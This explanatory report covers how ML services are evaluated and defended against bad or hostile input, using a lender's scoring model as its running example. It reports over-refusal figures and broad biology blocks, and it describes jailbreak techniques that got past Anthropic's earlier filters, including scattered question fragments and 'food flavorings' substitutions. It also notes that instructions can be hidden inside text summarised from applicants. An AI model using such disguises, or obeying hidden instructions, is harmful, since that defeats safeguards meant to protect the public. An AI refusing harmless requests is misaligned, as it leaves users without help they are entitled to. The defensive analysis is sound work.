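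Later work found more exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that enough wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the relationship appears partly because of the tests researchers chose. A model can rely on a shortcut, such as the background an object usually appears against, and most popular tests don't change the shortcut enough to expose that reliance.

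Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures that averages hide. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the relationship reversed, and found 55,000, about three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the familiar collections tended to be less accurate on these images, but gains on the remaining quarter outweighed this in the average.

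The search was designed to find such images, but the negative correlation is probably not due to chance, because it also appeared in models that were not used in the search. The reversed group varied widely in size and made up only about 6% of the images in a set of drawings.

### Why the line does not extend to attackers

A simplified mathematical model from Miller and colleagues shows why hostile inputs are different. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the change from familiar to unfamiliar data pushes every input in a random direction. A classifier is affected only by the part of the push along the direction it uses to separate the classes, which is typically about 1/√d of the whole. With 10,000 numbers, that part is about 1%, so the push affects all the classifiers only slightly and barely changes their ranking.

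An attacker who knows the classifier can change the input along exactly the direction the classifier uses, which makes the same amount of change about 100 times as effective. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also differ greatly in how much an attacker has to change the input to cause an error.

Systems that detect attacks can also be accurate on familiar data and fail on other data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal state to recognise malicious requests. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. An operator who relied on the first figure could wrongly believe that the classifier would reliably detect malicious requests.

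### Results by subgroup

The simplest alternative to a single average is to report results separately for each group. The lender's model might be correct for 92% of 9,000 applicants who are employees and 72% of 1,000 who are self-employed. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, and the lender would see the gap between the groups only if it split the results.

Developers often don't know which groups to look for. In hidden stratification, a labelled category contains unlabelled groups on which a model performs very differently. Kästner imagines a transcription start-up whose developers find such a group only because a customer complains that transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible.

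Models often fail particular groups because they learned a shortcut. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures and backgrounds in images, rare words in text and habits of clinical practice as such shortcuts. A standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, where water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A model can do well on average by using the background, but Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports an accuracy of only 57.3% on the worst group.

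Kumar also located the affected pictures without group labels, by making a fixed change to every training picture and recording whether the model's answer flipped. Answers rarely flipped for pictures that fit the shortcut, but flipped far more often for the exceptions, which the model had learned one by one. Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups were known.

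Small groups produce unreliable results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes groups with as few as two examples. A model choosing between two answers would get both examples right by guessing a quarter of the time. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 only rule out an error rate above about 6%. Splitting results by group also cannot reveal failures on a kind of request that is missing from the data, such as an attack nobody has tried yet.

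### Worst case over a defined set of changes

A team can also take requests that the model handles well and change them in specified ways. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes results of this kind:

| Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Different currency format | 96% | 91% |
| Prices | Typing errors | 96% | 80% |
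| Identifying a person in a sentence | Different language | 98% | 83% |
| Identifying a person in a sentence | Reworded templates | 98% | 71% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Distracting text added | 65% | 55% |

Each figure is an average for one change. An attacker can choose the change that works, so the relevant measure is worst-case accuracy, which is the share of requests that the model gets right under every permitted change. Suppose the permitted changes are ten spellings, and the model is 96% accurate with each. If it fails on the same requests every time, worst-case accuracy is also 96%. If the failures are independent, it is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, and if they never overlap, it is 60%. The ten averages are the same in all three cases.

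The team has to define the set of changes, and the result holds only for that set. If a program tries every change in the set, the result is exact. If there are too many to try, the program has to search, and a search that finds no failure may have missed one.

### Tests of expected behaviour

CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, borrows from ordinary software testing. Developers list the abilities a model should have and write many short tests for each. Some tests have a known answer. Others change an input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or move it in a known direction.

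For example, changing an applicant's name should not affect the lender's score. Raising the stated yearly income by 1,000 with nothing else changed should add 2 points. Adding "not" to "I want to cancel my application" should change the assistant's reply.

Tests of the last two kinds don't require knowing the right answer for a particular applicant, so the lender can run them without waiting to see who repays. They can also expose a problem with the interface contract. If the interface accepts an amount and a period, 48,000 a year and 4,000 a month should produce the same score, so a service that ignores the period will fail.

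However, a model can pass these tests and still be wrong. A model that declines everybody, for example, passes the test with the changed name. The developers' expectation can also be wrong, as when a change meant to add only noise removes a symptom from a patient's message. People also tend to write tests for mistakes that someone has already imagined.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing depends less on the tester's imagination. A fuzzer automatically alters valid requests and sends them to a test copy of the service. It might delete a field, repeat one a thousand times or replace a number with text. More advanced fuzzers, including GRIEF, keep any alteration that makes the software behave unusually and build on it.

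The fuzzing program can easily detect a crash, but it needs a rule for recognising a wrong answer. For example, some JSON parsers accept the value NaN, which stands for "not a number". If the lender's service accepts it as an income, the arithmetic produces a score of NaN. Most programming languages treat the comparison "NaN is at least 600" as false, so the service declines the applicant without reporting an error. The fuzzing program would catch this if it also checked that every score was an ordinary number.

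Combining fuzzing with tests of expected behaviour finds more silent failures than looking only for crashes. Neither method measures how often failures will happen. If 50 of a million generated requests crash the service, the crash rate in live use could be zero, or it could be very high once an attacker finds one of those requests.

### Delay to other users

None of these tests shows how a request affects other users unless the team measures that effect. One way is to send a steady stream of ordinary requests to a test server, add the suspicious request, and compare how long the ordinary requests take with and without it.

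The median and mean can also miss long delays. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 ordinary requests wait 0.2 seconds and the other 20 wait 30 seconds. The median is 0.2 seconds and the mean is about 0.8, which many teams would accept, but the 99th percentile is 30 seconds. Requests that never receive an answer need a separate count, as GRIEF's test with the blocked clients showed. Tests also need realistic hardware and traffic, since a fault may appear only when the server is busy.

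### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. With one answer per query, a query that fails once in 10,000 tries almost always looks the same as one that never fails. The paper therefore estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

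The highest of these probabilities turned out to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increased. If only one query in n has an elicitation probability above pₙ, then for large n:

−log pₙ ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

Jones and colleagues fitted the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the curve. For example, suppose the level exceeded by one query in 100 is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the level exceeded by one in 1,000 is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the forecast is:

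| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of each from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

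The new method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results was off by a factor of about 250. It also gave too low a figure 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, which suggests the method also works on more realistic measurements.

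The forecasts assume that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that distribution changes or attackers adapt. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

Later work has mostly improved the measurement of individual probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probability of single rare events precisely. It does not cover how risk grows with scale, which methods like that of Jones and colleagues address. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with a judge that can recognise any harmful answer. To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and then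 corrected for the change. If the altered model writes a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording a request often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

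They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests probably had near-copies in the first group. A new kind of request would be a harder test. The sampling method also requires access to the model's internals, and a lender that rents its assistant from another company doesn't have that access.

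## Rejecting, repairing or answering a bad input

Suppose the lender's service receives a full-time employee's application stating an income of 4,000, and a check flags the figure as unusually low. The applicant may be badly paid or have mistyped it, or the website may have sent a monthly figure again. The service can return an error, convert the value, answer with a warning, use a simpler fallback or pass the application to a person.

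### Five ways to respond

An error message gives the caller a chance to correct the request. It works best when it names the field and the problem, for example "income must be yearly". A vague message such as "invalid request" may make an applicant give up, but an overly detailed one such as "income must be at least 5,000" can show a dishonest applicant exactly what to enter.

Callers can also miss a refusal. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, explains that a reply still carries the success code, 200, when a safety filter declines the request. The "stop_reason" field contains the word "refusal", and the text may be empty, so a program that checks only the code could show its user a blank answer. A refusal can also arrive halfway through a reply, in which case the caller should discard the partial text. OpenAI returns an explicit error for some blocked requests,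 which programs are more likely to detect.

Converting a bad input gives the caller a normal answer, usually with no sign that anything was wrong. This is safe when the input has only one possible meaning, as when a number arrives as text. Multiplying an income of 4,000 by 12 is a guess that the applicant entered a monthly figure and earns 48,000 a year. If the applicant really earns 4,000 a year, the conversion gives them 88 undeserved points.

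When the service issues a warning, it returns a score with a note that the income looks odd. The website's code may compare the score with 600 and ignore the note, so a warning is useful only if someone has decided in advance what the caller should do about it.

A fallback is a simpler or more limited way to answer. The lender could keep a second scoring model that ignores stated income and relies on repayment history. It would be less accurate for most applicants, but a wrong income couldn't affect it. AI companies also use weaker models as fallbacks. In early 2026, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic offers developers a comparable fallback and tells them which model answered. If the fallback model is overloaded, the caller gets the original refusal, so a fallback needs spare capacity.

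Users may not realise they are getting a weaker answer. In June 2026, Willison described a policy for Anthropic's Fable 5 model to give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false alarms as the company refined its filters. A hidden restriction is harder for attackers to probe, but a developer whose harmless request triggers it gets a deliberately weakened answer without being told. Anthropic now lets users turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged conversation pauses.

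A human reviewer can do things the service can't, such as phone the applicant. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they may stop reading carefully if most flagged cases turn out to be fine. The lender also needs a rule for when no reviewer is available, so that a missing review doesn't become an automatic rejection.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the costs. The service should withhold an automatic answer when:

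probability of error × cost of an error > cost of withholding the answer

Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender 400 on average and a manual review costs 20. The review is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. If a warning is right one time in three, ignoring it costs 133 on average, so the lender should pay for the review. If it is right 3% of the time, ignoring it costs 12 on average, less than the review.

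The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error. If they correct only 80%, the break-even point rises to 20 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or 6.25%. The calculation also leaves out the harm to an applicant who loses a good loan, unless the lender chooses to count it.

How often a warning is right depends heavily on how common the problem is. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after replying and assigns the conversation a priority for human review. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier can also be wrong, so the share of all misuse that the method catches may differ from 78%.

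Suppose the lender had a check that caught 78% of bad applications and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 applications, assuming every uncaught bad application leads to a wrong decision.

| Bad applications | Caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Cost of reviews | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 780 | 990 | 44% | 35,400 | 312,000 |
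| 100 | 78 | 999 | 7% | 21,540 | 31,200 |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 20,160 | 3,200 |

The check is equally good in every row, but with only 10 bad applications the reviews cost about six times what they save. Reviewing only the most serious warnings can help. Zhang and colleagues' method caught 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier marked as high priority. Too many false alarms also lead people to ignore the real ones, as when Meta's engineers silenced their data alerts.

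If an error could be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of one can justify withholding the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic accepted that many harmless questions would go to a weaker model. In August 2026, after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, the company reported about 85% fewer of these biology fallbacks, with most of the reduction in everyday health and education questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic published no estimate of the probabilities or harms involved, so its decision was a judgement consistent with the rule rather than a calculation.

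### Should a service tolerate mistakes?

An old maxim of internet engineering is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) argues against applying it too widely. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, published the document as RFC 9413.

The maxim made sense for the early internet because specifications were imperfect, and two programmers could read the same sentence differently. If every program had rejected anything unexpected, much of the network wouldn't have worked.

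When the receiving program hides the mistake, the sender's programmer sees that everything works and never fixes it. Others make the same mistake without noticing, and soon every new receiving program has to tolerate it too. In one of Thomson and Schinazi's examples, some widely used servers dropped a secure connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty optional field. Browsers and other clients had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering this fault.

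Thomson and Schinazi recommend sending clear errors to whoever made the mistake, because a program that fails at once gets fixed. They allow exceptions for input that people write themselves, where flexibility can help, and for software that is hard to update, which may need temporary workarounds. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", since some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation.

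The same thing could happen at the lender. If the scoring service silently multiplied low incomes by 12, the website team would see sensible scores and leave its code alone. A partner site might copy that code, and any new model that used the same data would also need low incomes multiplied by 12. When the website later switched to yearly figures, the service would treat a student who earned 4,500 a year as earning 54,000, and the student would gain 99 points.

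Rejecting bad inputs can penalize people who didn't cause the error. An applicant can't fix the website's code, and a lender that rejected every record from a faulty partner site could lose 5% of its applications overnight. Language models are also useful largely because they can handle imperfect input, such as a question in which "loan" is misspelled.

The best policy depends on who can correct the mistake. The lender should reject misformatted input from programs, because a programmer can fix the cause once for everyone. It should accept more varied input from people but check its interpretation with them, for instance by asking "Is 4,000 your monthly or yearly income?" It can also accept both monthly and yearly figures by requiring a period with each amount. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish such documented flexibility from guessing, because every program then follows the same rules. Moonshot's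 service comes close to this when it renames tool-call identifiers to match Kimi K2's documented form.

If a new rule would cause existing callers' requests to be rejected, the lender can announce a date for enforcing it. Until then, the lender can accept those requests with a warning and record which callers still break the rule. Without a date, the exception is likely to become permanent.

### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

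A model abstains when it declines to answer because its confidence is too low. The lender might send every application with a score between 580 and 620 to a reviewer, since a small error could change those decisions.

Low confidence doesn't reliably identify strange inputs. If the website sends yearly income in cents, 48,000 becomes 4,800,000 and the score rises from 660 to 10,164. That is so far above the cutoff of 600 that the application would count as one of the lender's most confident approvals.

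Detecting unfamiliar inputs instead involves measuring how far a record is from the training data. An income of 4,800,000 would stand out. An income of 4,000 might not on its own, but it would alongside a full-time job and a mortgage payment of 1,200 a month. But unusual records aren't always wrong. Honest applicants with uncommon jobs would wait for a reviewer more often than others, and the lender should check that the delay is justified.

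Attackers can evade both methods because they choose what to send. An applicant who changes 40,000 to 45,000 submits a record that looks like thousands of genuine ones. If the false figure raises the score from 610 to 640, the application also leaves the range that reviewers check.

*False Sense of Security* found that detectors for language models also become less reliable on unfamiliar data. Attackers can exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters, which checked requests and replies separately. Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces, scattered them through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless unless it was read with the request that explained the substitution.

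These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the large difference between the two because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. They addressed this with a filter that reads each reply together with the request.

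### False refusals and extra computation

Anthropic has published measurements of how two generations of these filters affect refusals and computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for what Claude may and may not discuss, then trained classifiers on examples that a language model generated from those rules. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

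The 2026 version works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to values the model computes anyway. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that needs more computation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. The table compares this design with the previous filter and two intermediate versions.

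| Filter | Computation (previous filter = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filter | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the previous filter's computation, not the language model's. If the previous filter added 23.7% to the model's computation, the new one adds about 0.8%. That agrees with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

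The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% baseline in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one. Anthropic describes the refused queries as harmless, but the filter flagged 0.05% of all queries, and some of those may have been real attacks. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500.

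The evidence of better security is also limited, and much weaker than the evidence of savings in computation. At the previous filter's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, also found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most forbidden questions in a subject) against the two-stage version without the probe.

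These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't stop an applicant from lying about income. If the lender built its own filter, it could count the false alarms by first running the filter on live requests without blocking any. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% this way, on a month of traffic from December 2025.

An operator can also make failed attacks more expensive. Anthropic charges for some refusals, including those for biology, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its filters. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, but a customer whose harmless request triggers one of those filters still pays.

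### Why "internal" does not mean trusted

Members of the public supply the incomes and letters that the lender's website sends, so the scoring team needs to check them even though the website runs on the company's own network and belongs to colleagues. A trusted program can forward untrusted text, and a summary of an applicant's letter can still contain the applicant's hidden instructions.

Thomson and Schinazi describe a similar problem in internet routing. Networks tell their neighbours which routes they offer, and a network can spread an invalid value by copying details from another's message without checking them. The original rule required networks to reset the whole connection after an invalid message, but many operators didn't follow it. Some treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard set precise rules for different errors. The lender could likewise reject one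 bad application without blocking everything from the partner site that sent it.

Permissions limit what untrusted text can do. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends reviewing every proposed tool call before it runs. The surrounding software should deny unauthorised calls, pause ambiguous or risky ones for human approval, keep a log, and block the action if no review is available. An instruction that tricks the model can't change permissions enforced by ordinary code.

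The service also needs to distinguish between people who send requests through the same caller. If an organisation doesn't give each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may respond to suspicious requests by temporarily suspending the whole organisation's access to certain models. With identifiers, it can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Similarly, the scoring service can't tell applicants apart if the lender's website sends every application under one key. The website should pass on an identifier for each applicant, so that the service can set separate limits and work budgets for each applicant and for the website as a whole.

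Finally, someone has to be responsible for the input contract. Thomson and Schinazi argue that fixing one faulty program is far more efficient in the long run than working around it, and that the best approach may be to contact its developer. Teams can do this only if they know whom to contact. At the lender, a named owner could approve changes to fields, keep a list of the programs that call the model, and remove temporary conversions when their deadlines pass.

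### Changing the process instead of the model

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should change the process around a model before trying to make the model itself resist attacks. Training a model to resist attacks can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as standard training, and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

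They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of requests that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other requests. If all errors cost the same, the models break even when:

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which gives z = A × p

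If a lender's model is 90% accurate and 0.5% of its requests are hostile, z is 0.45 percentage points, and the robust model is worth using only if it loses less accuracy than that. The cost of the extra training lowers this limit further.

The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. The general formula printed in the paper contains mistakes, but the same reasoning gives the following, where r is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error:

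z = r × p × A ÷ (1 − p + r × p)

If a thief takes a loan of 8,000 and disappears, the attack costs 20 times as much as an ordinary error, which costs 400. The lender could then accept a loss of 8.2 points. Raff and colleagues recognise this problem and exempt banks and other financial institutions from their advice, along with governments and companies that supply models to others.

Such a lender can still make attacks rarer by changing its processes. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a verified account before the model will answer, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly so that known tricks stop working, and checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If these measures cut hostile requests from 0.5% to 0.05%, the loss of accuracy the lender can accept in exchange for a robust model falls from 8.2 points to 0.9, which makes such a model much harder to justify.

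They also apply their suggestions to eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a Chinese government tax office's face recognition, and obtained 77 million dollars with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been safer than relying on faces. In another, researchers studied the antivirus program Cylance on their own computers and found text that made malicious files look safe. Raff and colleagues accept that a more robust model was one of the few workable defences, because anyone could buy the product and examine it. These are plausible expert judgements, but Raff and colleagues did not test the suggested changes.

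The argument works best when there is a chance to intervene after the model produces its output and before the harm occurs. A lender can hold a suspicious loan for a day before paying it out. But a chat model's reply reaches the user at once, and if it contains instructions for a weapon, a later review can't take them back. Having a person read every reply first would make the chat too slow to use.

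The operator can still restrict who may ask or put a filter between the model and the user. One such measure, Anthropic's broad block on biology questions, also affected people with harmless questions. The filter is itself a model that attackers can study, so it has to be robust even if the main model isn't. Bugs in the surrounding code can also weaken this protection. In Sharma and colleagues' study, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one tester had found a universal jailbreak.

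Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, began posting racist messages, so its output was itself the harm. Raff and colleagues suggest that staff should have reviewed the incoming data and each new version of the model. That process change would have made it harder for users to teach the bot racist language, but it wouldn't have stopped them from tricking an approved version into a single offensive reply. The lender's assistant could also cause harm through its output, by promising an applicant an interest rate that doesn't exist. Ordinary code can prevent that by inserting every quoted rate from an official table, but no such table exists for general advice about whether to borrow.
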